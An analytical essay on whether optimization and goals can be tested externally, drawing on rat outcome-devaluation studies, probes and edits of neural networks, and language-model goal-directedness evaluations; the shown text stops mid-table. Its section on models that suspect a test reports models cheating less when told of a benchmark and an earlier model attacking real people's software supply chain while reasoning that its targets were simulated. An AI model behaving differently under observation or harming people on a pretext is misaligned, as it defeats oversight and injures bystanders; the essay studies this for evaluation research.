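Altair's answer, in *Draft: Detecting optimization* (2023), uses Bayes' rule. A fair coin has about a one-in-a-million chance of giving 20 heads in a row, the same as for any other sequence of 20. But if one coin in 10,000 always lands heads, the odds after 20 heads are about 100 to 1 that the coin is one of these. A coin could also be rigged to give one particular jumbled sequence, but this is so unlikely beforehand that a fair coin remains the better explanation of that sequence. Altair generalizes this with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. If a short program can produce the state a system has reached, the state probably didn't arise by chance.

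This is a good way to detect that something other than chance produced the result, but it is less good at detecting optimization, because ten two-headed coins look the same as ten ordinary coins that somebody has turned heads up. Altair suggests also checking whether the process still reaches its target in other environments and whether its internal structure looks built for steering.

A more recent proposal, Daniel C's *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025), tries to do without the observer's probabilities. It treats optimization as reducing the entropy, or disorder, of one part of the world. Total entropy can't fall, so an optimizer has to release waste heat, fill up its memory, or use information it already has about the thing it is changing. His example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts gas molecules by opening and closing a small door.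 The demon must keep a record of where the molecules came from, so its free memory limits how much more sorting it can do. Daniel C argues that this limit can't depend on what an observer believes, and he measures entropy by the length of the shortest program that describes the state.

That would make the demon's capacity objective, apart from the choice of programming language and of how finely to divide the states. But it wouldn't supply an ordering. Gathering the gas on the left takes as much memory as gathering it on the right, so we can't infer from the fall in entropy which side the demon was trying to fill.

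### Returning after a disturbance

A simpler way to test whether someone is arranging the coins is to turn one over and see whether it gets turned back. Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, builds this test into his definition of an optimizing system. Such a system tends to move from a wide range of starting states, its basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. The system includes both whatever does the optimizing and whatever it acts on.

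| System | Disturbance | Result | Optimizing system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | Push it up the side | It rolls back to the bottom | Yes |
| Room with a heater and a thermostat set to 20° | Open a window for an hour | The room cools, then returns to about 20° | Yes |
| Growing tree | Cut off a branch | It keeps growing toward full size | Yes |
| Capped bottle of water | Put some of the water outside | The water stays outside | No |

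Flint discusses versions of all these except the thermostat, which fits the same pattern. Each system passes only within limits, if it passes at all. The ball won't roll back if somebody carves it into a cube, and a thermostat with no cooling can't hold a room at 20° when it is 30° outside.

Flint also describes differences of degree. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over a barrier, which gravity can't do, so the ball and robot together withstand more kinds of disturbance than the ball alone. Some systems are also easier to retarget. Turning the thermostat's dial changes the target temperature, but redirecting the ball means reshaping the bowl, and changing the shape of a tree's leaves means altering the genes in all its cells.

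Filan (2018) introduced the bottle cap example in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* to argue against a different definition, which says that a system optimizes something to the extent that there would be much less of it if the system were missing or doing something random. Without the cap, the water would evaporate or spill, so the cap would count as an optimizer. By the same reasoning, a man's liver would be optimizing his bank balance, because he couldn't earn money without it. Flint's definition excludes the capped bottle because the water merely stays where it is. Flint thinks the question of whether the liver is optimizing the bank balance has no answer, just as it makes no sense to ask whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting.

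Filan later noticed that the definition also excludes some real optimizers. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* adapts a thought experiment about moral responsibility to describe optimizers that make no difference to the outcome. For instance, a woman might carefully keep a room at 20° while a backup heater is set to do the same if she stops.

Filan wants a definition that refers to a system's inner workings, so that people could recognize a dangerous optimizer without running it. In a later review of his post, he wrote that as far as he knew, nobody had developed one.

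Flint's test, by contrast, requires running the system, but almost anyone can do it. One of his examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. He says it will recover if someone overwrites the estimate with any number while it runs. This isn't quite true of the code he prints. If the new estimate is −1, the program settles on *minus* the square root of two, and if it is 100, the estimates grow until the program crashes. So people can refute a claim about how far a basin extends. But Flint could respond by describing a smaller basin, and the program would still be an optimizing system.

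*Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) applies a similar test to Lenia, a simulation in which some patterns on a grid maintain themselves like simple creatures. The experimenters erased parts of each creature and counted how often it regained its shape. They call the set of disturbances a creature can survive its "cognitive domain", but a reader could accept all the measurements without agreeing that a pattern on a grid has cognition.

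### Disputes about results and disputes about labels

Flint and a critic who finds it absurd to say that a ball optimizes can agree on where the ball will roll after any push and what will happen if somebody carves it into a cube. No experiment on the ball would surprise either of them.

The philosopher David Chalmers discusses such cases in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). He calls a dispute merely verbal if people are concerned with some subject other than words, and nothing crucial to that subject depends on how they use the words. One way to check is to ban the disputed word and see what disagreement is left. If we ban "cause" in the hospital example, supporters of the confounder graph and supporters of the flare-up graph still expect recovery rates on the drug that are 12 points apart. Flint and his critic, however, no longer disagree about the ball if we ban "optimize".

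Much of the disagreement about optimization is like this. When a reader suggested that Altair's framework would count a solar flare as an optimization process, he accepted that it probably would. He treats optimization as a weak notion that includes balls rolling into basins, and agents as a special kind of optimizer. Dovetail, the research group he leads, takes the same view in *Defining optimization* but acknowledges that no formal definition is generally accepted. People who reject this usage don't expect solar flares to behave any differently.

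But dismissing the whole subject would be premature. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* warns that anyone who calls a philosophical debate merely verbal takes on a heavy burden of proof. And a dispute can be verbal even when its topic is real. People who argue about whether something is a hill or a mountain, for example, agree that it exists.

A label can also hide a disagreement about results. A critical review posted under Flint's essay objects that his definition puts advanced AI in the same class as pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different remedies. The reviewer says the definition leaves out learning, which lets an agent steer many different worlds toward an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. A thermostat can't adapt if its heater has been rewired to cool the room, but a person at the switch would soon notice and turn it off. If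 two people disagree about whether a new machine would cope with such a change, their dispute is about results, and they can settle it by making the change.

### When someone states the objective

The best reply to premise 5, that goal-directedness and optimization have no external test, is that people routinely test optimizers. To find out whether a chess program is good at winning, a tournament organizer can toss a coin before each game to decide whether the program or a random player chooses the moves, and then count the wins. A delivery company can test route-planning software in the same way by comparing fuel bills. Neither test requires a theory of optimization, and either could show that the software performs worse than expected.

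These are randomized trials that measure the average causal effect of a program on a stated objective. Even the definition that Filan rejected can be turned into a decent experiment. Someone could put caps on a random half of 200 bottles and weigh the water a month later. The caps would have a large, undisputed effect, but people could still disagree about whether a cap is an optimizer. Drug trials also need a baseline, such as a placebo or an older drug, and the experimenters say which one they used, so the baseline isn't a special difficulty here.

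So premise 5 is false if optimization means success at a stated objective under stated conditions. Success in general is harder to test. Hibbard (2008) proved a "no free lunch" result for a finite version of Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's success over many environments. Results of this kind show that no agent does better than any other on average if every possible environment counts equally. A general score therefore depends on how much weight the tester gives each environment.

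The reply also doesn't settle which objective a system has when nobody has stated one or the stated one may be wrong. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, avoid that question by making the objective an input. They define an optimizer as a rule that takes an amount of power, a target function and starting probabilities, and returns new probabilities. With no power, the probabilities stay the same. More power never lowers the target's expected value, and as power grows without limit, that value approaches the highest possible.

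In one example, the probability of each state x is proportional to p(x)e^(kg(x)), where p is the starting probability, k the power and g the target. This formula works well for proving theorems about a known target, but it can't reveal an unknown one from a single set of results, because some g fits any set of nonzero probabilities exactly. An observer would have to change the power and check whether the same g still fitted.

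Cross and colleagues also describe an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction. It agrees with people about every outcome except a crash, which it likes best. Suppose engineers first test it with a safety catch that stops both trains from turning at once. If all the available settings are equally likely to begin with and the power is 10, the formula gives:

| Outcome | Value to people | Value to the agent | Probability, catch on | Probability, catch off |
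|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 88% | 26% |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 12% | 4% |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1% | 0.2% |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 | 0% | 70% |

An agent that shared people's values would produce the same percentages with the catch on, so the engineers could run the test a million times without telling the two apart. That agent would crash the trains about once in 9,000 runs if the catch were off.

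## Experiments that look for goals in animals and language models

The engineers at the railway junction could not tell the two agents apart because both behaved the same way while the safety catch was on. Psychologists have a similar problem with a hungry rat that presses a lever that delivers food. The rat may press because it wants the food and has learned that pressing produces it. Or getting food after earlier presses may have strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it, so that the rat now presses without expecting anything. As long as the rat stays hungry and the lever works, both explanations predict the same behaviour.

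Behaviourists such as Clark Hull and B. F. Skinner credited the rat with less thought than psychologists do today. According to the review *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, researchers now recognise both goal-directed actions, which an animal performs with the goal in memory, and habits, which it performs more automatically, without the goal in memory. To test whether a rat presses a lever out of habit or to get food, researchers change the food's value to the rat and leave the lever unchanged. This procedure, called outcome devaluation, is probably the best candidate for an external test of goals.

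### Spoiling the food

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the classic version in *Instrumental responding following reinforcer devaluation* (1981). Hungry rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of food pellet and occasionally received a second kind regardless of what they did. The experimenters then removed the lever and made the rats ill by injecting them with lithium chloride after they ate one of the two foods, until they refused that food. Finally, the experimenters returned the lever, but pressing it no longer produced food.

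| | Earned by pressing | Arrived free | Followed by illness | Pressing in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Food A | Food B | Food A | Less |
| Group 2 | Food A | Food B | Food B | More |

Both groups had eaten both foods in the same box, and both had been ill. A general loss of appetite or a dislike of the box would therefore have affected them equally. The groups differed only in whether the spoiled food was the one they had worked for.

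The final test has to take place without food. Otherwise the rats might press less simply because each press brings something disgusting. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* describes rats that kept pressing when no food arrived, even though they had come to find the food disgusting. One group pressed less once the food returned, but the food itself could have been punishing them.

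The result could have gone the other way, as it had in Adams's 1980 paper, *Post-conditioning devaluation of an instrumental reinforcer has no effect on extinction performance* ("extinction" here means a test without reward). In 1982 he reported that the amount of training mattered. Rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed less when the food was spoiled, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. The same outward behaviour had apparently started as a goal-directed action and become a habit.

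Later experimenters often skip the poison and let the animal eat its fill of one food. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice drank one flavour of a nutritional drink for 45 minutes before the test. Mice with limited training then pressed the lever less if they had drunk the flavour they had been earning than if they had drunk a different one. Each mouse went through both conditions, so it served as its own comparison. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* describes a version with two levers that had earned different foods. During five minutes without rewards, the rats pressed the lever for the devalued food less than the other lever, whether or not they had been given cocaine earlier. Because both levers were available at the same time, tiredness or a general lack of interest could not explain the preference.

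### Breaking the link between pressing and food

Spoiling the food tests whether the animal's behaviour depends on the food's value, but not whether the animal has learned that pressing the lever *causes* food to arrive. The sight of the lever might merely remind it of food and prompt it to act. A companion test, contingency degradation, breaks the causal link between pressing and food without making the food less attractive.

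Suppose a rat's lever press has a 5% chance of producing food within a second, and no food comes in a second without a press. The experimenter then adds free food, so that a second without a press also has a 5% chance of food. Food follows a press as often as before, but in the terms of the hospital trial, the average causal effect of pressing on food has dropped from 5 percentage points to zero. Lynn Hammond reported in 1980 that rats press much less after this kind of change. They might press less only because the free food makes them full, so later experimenters used two levers that earned different foods and gave away only one of the foods. The rats cut back mainly on the lever that earned the free food.

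Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson turned the two tests into criteria for intentional action in *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990). On their account, an animal acts intentionally only if its behaviour depends on both a belief that the action causes the outcome and a desire for that outcome. Contingency degradation provides evidence about the belief, and devaluation about the desire.

The criteria exclude some behaviour that looks purposeful. Rajcic and Søgaard note, for example, that walking up to food isn't necessarily intentional. Heyes and Dickinson drew on an experiment by Wayne Hershberger, who built a runway in which a food bowl retreated twice as fast as a chick walked toward it and came closer if the chick walked away. The chicks faced much the same problem as the mouse on ice that has to set off left to slide right, but they kept chasing the bowl. In an ordinary pen, an observer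 could have predicted their movements accurately by assuming that they wanted food and knew how to get it.

### How good a test it is

Devaluation does well on the five conditions for an external test. A technician can count lever presses without a theory of desire. Someone who thinks rewards only stamp in responses has to predict no difference between Adams and Dickinson's groups, while someone who thinks rats work for the food has to predict one, so they can agree beforehand on what each result would mean. Adams himself got both results. Laboratories can repeat the test cheaply, and it shows what the animal will do when the outcome stops being worth having, which is something people want to know when they ask about goals. It is also a randomized experiment if the rats are randomly assigned which food is spoiled.

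So premise 5, that goal-directedness has no external test, is too strong as a claim about rats and levers. But the test takes several things for granted:

- The experimenter has already guessed which outcome matters. A rat that pressed because it liked the click of the food dispenser would keep pressing after she spoiled the food, and she would wrongly call this a habit.
- The devaluation has worked. The amphetamine experimenters could check this because their rats visited the food tray less often, even while pressing as much as before.
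- The animal knows the new value. Rats that learned to press while hungry may carry on when full, unless they have previously eaten that food on a full stomach and found it less appealing.
- The choice is between a habit and a goal-directed action. A short program with the rule "press if pressing produces food and food is worth having" would pass both tests. Nobody needs to worry that a rat is such a program, but people who study software do.

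The last assumption matters most for machines. As with the thermostat, someone can accept every result and still think a goal requires something more.

Even moving the test from rats to humans has been difficult. In *Shifting the balance between goals and habits* (2018), Sanne de Wit and colleagues report five failed attempts to produce habits in people by overtraining them. Two experiments used versions of a task about avoiding something unpleasant, one required people to stop responding for rewards that had lost their value, and two were attempts to repeat the only published success. Longer training did not make people less sensitive to devaluation in any of the five. People may need far more practice than a laboratory can offer. Or volunteers who learn that a snack no longer counts may work out what the experimenter is looking for and think before responding, in which case the experiment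 would miss habits they have at home.

### Separating willingness from ability

A rat that has stopped pressing a lever can still press it, but a language model that fails at a task may lack the ability to do it, so its failure is poor evidence about its goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes ability as a confounder in tests of behaviour.

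In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) define goal-directedness as how far a model uses its abilities toward the goal in its instructions. They first measure the separate skills a task requires, then calculate how well a model with those skills would do if it used them fully, and compare this with the model's actual performance. The tasks involve simulated building blocks and require gathering information, thinking hard and carrying out plans.

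Suppose, for example, that stacking blocks at random gives towers averaging 10 cm, and that a model's measured skills should allow it to average 20 cm. If its towers average 16 cm, it has added 6 of the possible 10 cm and scores 60%. A less skilled model that reaches its maximum average of 14 cm scores 100%, even though its towers are shorter.

Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that most were not fully goal-directed. The models' goal-directedness scores were fairly consistent across tasks and differed from their task performance. Prompts meant to motivate the models had only a moderate effect. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but the method still applies.

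The test's weak point is how it measures skills. It can mistake a model that holds back equally on the separate skills and the whole task for one doing its best, and a model that tries hard but combines skills badly for an unwilling one. The test also uses a goal given in the instructions, much as the tournament organizer tested a chess program on the goal of winning. A low score therefore shows that the model isn't fully pursuing the stated goal, but not whether it is pursuing another one.

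### Useless keys

Arghal and colleagues looked for other influences on behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, steer through small grids to a goal square, one step at a time. The model received the whole grid as text. It chose an optimal move 97% of the time on grids seven squares wide and 79% of the time on grids fifteen wide. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a bias towards one direction.

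They then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs. Three-quarters of its wasted moves in that grid were toward the key. In another grid, two paths to the goal were equally short, and one had a useless key on it. The model collected that key in 67% of runs.

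This resembles a devaluation test, although Arghal and colleagues don't present it as one. They removed the reason to fetch the key and checked whether the model still went for it. The fall from 100% to 17% suggests that the model mostly fetches keys as a means to something else. The remaining 17% might be equivalent to a habit. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that it comes from training text in which keys usually mean progress in a game.

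The evidence from the two-path grid is weaker. A model with no preference between the paths might take each about half the time, but a model could also favour one for a reason unrelated to the key. The model reached the goal slightly less often with the key present (71%) than in an identical grid without it (76%). With about 100 runs of each kind, chance could easily produce that gap.

### Reading a goal from inside

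Arghal and colleagues also tried to find out what the model represented while it chose. They used probes, small classifiers trained to predict some fact from a network's internal activity. If a probe can predict where the goal square is, the activity contains information about the goal's location.

The better of their two kinds of probe labelled about 70% of squares correctly as wall, open space, agent or goal. It was imprecise about positions and tended to mark several neighbouring squares as the goal, but its best guess was on average less than two steps off, even on the largest grids. A second set of probes decoded plans. One of them predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time from activity recorded just before the model answered, compared with 25% for random guessing. It predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7% of the time from activity recorded before the model began to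 reason. Random guessing would do so about 0.1% of the time, but this is an easy standard to beat because a path to a goal often continues in the same direction.

The decoded maps can help separate mistakes about the world from a failure to pursue the goal. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 58% were right on the map the probe decoded. Arghal and colleagues suggest that in those cases the model was heading for the goal using an inaccurate map. That is plausible, but the real grid explained the model's moves better overall. On average, 87% of moves were best on the real grid and 83% on the decoded one. The decoded maps did better when the researchers allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, but that also makes it easier for any move to count as right.

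Other researchers have tried to detect goal-directedness itself. In *Towards measuring goal-directedness in AI systems* (2024), Xu and Rivera trained networks with two kinds of reward. A sparse reward is zero almost everywhere, like a prize for leaving a maze, whereas a dense reward gives something at nearly every step. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, Xu and Rivera then trained classifiers to tell the two kinds of network apart from their internal activity, on the assumption that sparse rewards produce goal-directed networks. Such a classifier can show which kind of reward a network was trained with, but it detects goals only if the assumption is true, which needs a separate test. One test would be to check whether the networks it labels goal-directed are also the ones that change their behavior when an outcome loses its value.

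Rajcic and Søgaard, who doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, ran a probing experiment to test whether a classifier could identify a network's task from its raw weights. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks that involved separating two clouds of points. Linear and nonlinear classifiers both did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal.

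The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a simple classifier has trouble telling from raw weights which task a network has learned. Shuffling the units in a hidden layer changes the list of weights but not what the network does. One could still identify the task by giving the network points from both tasks and counting its errors. The result also doesn't conflict with that of Arghal and colleagues, because they read the activity of a single model, where each unit keeps the same role from one grid to the next.

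Rajcic and Søgaard also object to probes on conceptual grounds. They imagine a mouse that has learned to find cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. A perfect probe would detect yellow but not cheese. Whether that would be a failure depends on the probe's purpose. For predicting what the mouse would do with a lemon, detecting yellow would be more useful than detecting cheese.

### Redirecting a maze-solver

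A successful probe shows an association between internal activity and the goal's location, but it doesn't show that the network uses that activity to choose its moves. The hospital's register likewise didn't show that the drug caused recovery. To find out whether the network uses the activity, researchers have to change it and see whether the moves change.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for goals in a network that controlled a simulated mouse in a maze. During training, the cheese had always been near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers found eleven channels, or sheets of internal activity laid out like the maze, that tracked the position of the cheese. They could often draw the mouse to a different square by changing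 the activity in those channels, and sometimes changing one number in one channel was enough.

An experimenter who edits a network can run it twice in the same maze, once with the edit and once without, so she observes both potential outcomes of a single case, which a doctor can't do with a patient. This avoids what Holland called the fundamental problem of causal inference, and she doesn't need a control group to learn whether the edit changed the mouse's route in that maze. Repeating the comparison over many mazes gives an average causal effect.

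It is harder to say whether the edited activity was a goal or a belief. The edit may have changed the network's information about where the cheese was without changing whatever made it go to cheese, just as a driver who is told that the petrol station has moved will take a different route with the same goal. In Heyes and Dickinson's terms, that would be a change of belief. The researchers also recorded the difference that cheese made to the network's activity and subtracted it, after which the mouse largely ignored the cheese. This looks more like devaluation, but the network might have stopped detecting the cheese at all. A better experiment would remove only the mouse's tendency to go to the cheese and leave the cheese's position readable in the network.

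An edit can also put a network into a state that never occurs in normal running, so its effect may be poor evidence of how the network usually works. Edits gave only partial control over the maze-solver, because information about the cheese was spread over several channels and the network still tended to head for the corner.

When an edit has no effect, the result is just as hard to interpret. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of their model's activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. Changing one layer at a time, at the points in the text where their probes had read the map, didn't change the model's choices. The choices shifted only when they changed every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Arghal and colleagues leave open whether the map they decoded affects those choices. It might be a by-product that the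 model never uses, or the model might hold the same information in many places, so that changing one copy isn't enough.

### Models that suspect a test

Rats don't know that psychologists are studying what they want, but language models often write that they may be in a test, and this could change what they do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people keep track of AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), says that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether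 it was being evaluated.

Clinical trials deal with a related problem by blinding, which means keeping patients from knowing which treatment they are getting. Blinding worked badly in the trial of hormone replacement therapy, but even well-blinded patients usually know that they are in a trial. That knowledge affects both arms alike, so it tends to cancel out when the arms are compared. A model's suspicion that it is being tested may cancel out in the same way if an experimenter compares two versions of a test and the model is equally suspicious of both. The experimenter then learns how the change affects a model that suspects a test, although people mostly want to know what the model will do when nobody is testing it.

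In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared model behavior in tests and in real use at OpenAI. They looked at long tasks in which a model runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models succeeded less often in the tests than in comparable real use, the opposite of what one might expect. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation made a large one, and the direction depended on whether the stated purpose was true. This suggests that models respond more to what the experimenter seems to be looking for than to being tested. The human volunteers in devaluation experiments may also have responded to what they thought the experimenter was looking for.

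A quick experiment on a different company's model got a different result from Hsu and Arnesen's. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation designed to tempt it to cheat. Adding one sentence that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single environment. The added sentence also hints at what the benchmark measures, so the result may not conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's.

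Both experiments estimate the effect of telling a model about a test, not the effect of the model suspecting one. If a model already suspects a test in nearly every run, telling it gives it little new information. Measuring the effect of suspicion would require removing the suspicion, perhaps by editing the model's activity, and then showing that the edit removed nothing else.

Researchers can also look for suspicion of a test in a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, discusses Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, the internal readings appeared to connect awareness of a test with a specific choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema complains, these figures don't show whether the awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much.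 The 43% and the 96% come from different tests. They also measure different things, because a model can consider whether it is being tested without acting on the thought.

Researchers also cannot take a model's written suspicions that it is being tested at face value. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in July 2026 in which an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack the software supply chain of real people unconnected to the test it was taking. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A model's written claim that it is only in a test is therefore a doubtful excuse for bad behaviour, and Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers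 to count such behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that everything is simulated.

The most direct check on all this is to compare tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, but this works only for situations that have already come up. There may be no records to compare with for a situation that nobody wants to happen even once, such as a model having the chance to disable its own monitoring.

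## Judging a concept without a decisive experiment

If premise 5 is true in the most important cases, no experiment can show what a machine would aim at in a situation that people consider too dangerous to create. Even then, a theory of goals could be right, and people could have good reasons to believe it. Mathematicians and scientists accepted exact definitions of computation, information and force without anything like a randomized trial, though for different reasons in each case.

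### Computation

Logicians in the 1930s wanted to know which functions a person can calculate by following fixed rules, without insight or luck. Alonzo Church proposed the recursive functions, defined by Kurt Gödel and Jacques Herbrand, or equivalently the lambda-definable functions, which he had defined with Stephen Kleene. Alan Turing proposed the functions that a simple imaginary machine can compute by reading and writing symbols on a tape. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Church and Kleene proved that the recursive and lambda-definable functions are the same, and Turing soon proved that his own definition was equivalent. Church and Turing had also each used their own definitions to prove that no fixed method can decide, for every formula in the standard logic of "all" and "some", whether it is a theorem.

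Nobody can prove that these definitions capture the everyday idea of following rules, because that idea isn't a mathematical object. Sevilla Molina and Rogstad's *Church-Turing thesis* treats the claim as inductive and notes that people often take the equivalence of the definitions as evidence for it. The equivalence is good evidence because the definitions came from different lines of thought and might easily have picked out different functions. The equivalence of causal graphs and potential outcomes is similar evidence that the two schools were studying the same thing.

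Equivalence alone didn't persuade everyone. According to ProofWiki's *Church's Thesis*, Gödel did not accept the thesis until he had seen Turing's work. Turing had broken down what a clerk does when she calculates on paper. She looks at a few symbols, changes one according to a rule and moves to a neighbouring part of the page. Turing argued that a machine could imitate every such step. Readers could check this against their own experience of doing sums. They could also look for a counterexample, but nobody has found a procedure that a clerk can follow and a Turing machine can't.

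Definitions of agency don't agree like this, even about whether a thermostat is an agent. Some of the disagreement may come from people defining different things. But nobody has analyzed wanting the way Turing analyzed calculating, perhaps because people can't watch themselves form a desire as they can watch themselves do a sum.

### Information

Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) addressed the practical problem of reproducing in one place a message chosen in another. It extended earlier work to cover noise and the savings possible when messages have a regular structure. Shannon measured the information a source produces by its entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible symbol. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, and a coin that lands heads 89% of the time has an entropy of 0.5 bits.

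Shannon proved that only a formula of this form satisfies a few plausible conditions, but he wrote that its real justification lay in its implications. The most important of these are his coding theorems:

- Someone can record 1,000 tosses of the biased coin in about 500 binary digits. No method that reliably recovers the tosses can use many fewer on average.
- If a line flips 11% of the digits at random, people can send messages over it with as few errors as they like at any rate below 0.5 bits per digit, but not at a higher rate.

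Engineers already wanted to know how short they could make a message and how fast they could send it, and they could count the digits without knowing about entropy. Shannon's theorems each establish both what is possible and what isn't, so a rival measure that gave different numbers would give wrong answers to those questions.

At least one result about optimization has a similar form. LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* page lists a post called *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, on a theorem by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd. Suppose a fairly tossed coin lies under a cup, and you can turn the coin over or leave it alone. Without looking, you can't make heads any likelier than tails. A glimpse that is right 89% of the time gives you 0.5 bits of information. If you turn the coin over whenever you think you saw tails, it will show heads 89% of the time, and its entropy will have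 fallen by 0.5 bits. Touchette and Lloyd proved that the extra fall in entropy from looking can't exceed the information the glimpse provides.

That limit on steering is real and doesn't depend on anyone's intuitions about agents. But it applies equally to someone who wants tails, so it doesn't help identify a goal. The same is true of the limit on Maxwell's demon.

### Force

People felt pushes and pulls long before anyone could define force. They could measure force by how far a spring stretched, but they needed a reason to think the stretch measured anything general. The main reason is the law that force equals mass times acceleration. If a spring held at a fixed stretch accelerates a 1 kg trolley at 2 metres per second squared, it should accelerate a 2 kg trolley at 1. Two such springs side by side should accelerate the 1 kg trolley at 4.

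Any of these predictions could have failed. If physicists measured force only by multiplying mass by acceleration, the law would be true by definition, but they can also measure force with the spring. They trust the concept because the relation keeps holding between quantities they can measure separately.

Everitt and colleagues may have the beginnings of something comparable, because they separate a language model's performance into ability and willingness. A model that achieves 60% of the possible improvement over random choices when stacking blocks should achieve about 60% on other tasks too, if the figure describes the model and not the task. For example, it should score about 11 points on a task where random choices would score 5 and full use of its skills would score 15. These percentages were fairly consistent across tasks, but the tasks all involved simulated blocks, whereas the law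 of force covers everything from trolleys to planets.

### Definitions that hold up under pressure

In *Why Agent Foundations?*, Wentworth (2022) argues that AI safety depends on finding definitions this robust. He starts from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good sign of what people want when they try hard to maximise it. In his example, planners rewarded a Soviet nail factory for the number of nails it made and got huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. When they rewarded total weight instead, they got heavy lumps of steel. He calls a definition that doesn't fail in this way a "True Name".

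He illustrates the idea with an electronic device that leaks a radio signal. Its designers might require zero correlation between the signal and the secrets inside, but a signal can meet that requirement and still reveal a secret. Suppose a secret is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the leaked signal is its square. The correlation is zero, yet anyone who picks up a 0 knows the secret. A better requirement is zero *mutual information*, the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here the mutual information is 0.92 bits, so the designers would reject this design. If the mutual information is zero, nobody can learn anything about the secrets from the radio signal alone.

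Even the better requirement covers only what the designers have thought of. Suppose the device broadcasts whether a secret bit matches a random bit, and the random bit also affects how much electricity the device uses. Neither the radio signal nor the electricity use reveals the secret by itself, but someone who measures both can work it out. The definition of mutual information is fine, but the designers didn't apply it to the signal and the electricity use together. People with a perfect definition of a goal could similarly overlook something relevant when they apply it to a machine.

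Wentworth would look for a True Name by examining many instances of a concept and trying to extract the same formula from each. His "acid test" is to prove, mathematically and by experiment, that whatever satisfies the definition also has the other properties people expect. The goal-directedness formula has trouble passing this test, because people expect a mouse that wants cheese to get more of it as its skill improves, but a mouse that always avoids cheese scores just as well.

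He accepts that people sometimes succeed without the right definition. Competition and reputation solved the problem of bad nails before anyone had a mathematical theory of markets. But people also got markets and encryption wrong repeatedly, often with disastrous results, and he worries that with advanced AI they would discover the mistake too late.

A common objection is that some concepts have no such definition. Several lineages of animals have separately evolved a crab-like shape, and biologists study them without expecting to find a formula for being a crab. A clean theory can also be too far removed from the question people care about to answer it. The laws of physics govern how proteins fold, but scientists still needed the machine-learning system AlphaFold to predict their shapes. Defenders of the search for a definition reply that heat and motion also looked like loose collections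 of facts until someone found the right concepts. These examples show that both outcomes are possible, but they don't show whether goals have such a definition.

### Construct validity

Psychologists have long had to measure things such as anxiety and intelligence without an agreed standard to check the measurements against. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) set out a method for this in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They call the attribute behind a test score a construct, and say that people make clear what a construct is by stating the laws in which it occurs. These laws form a "nomological network", and some of them must involve something observable.

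They imagine a questionnaire that might measure proneness to anxiety, and compare its scores with other facts about the same people:

| Compared with the questionnaire | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Sweating palms on being told of failing a psychology exam | 0.50 |
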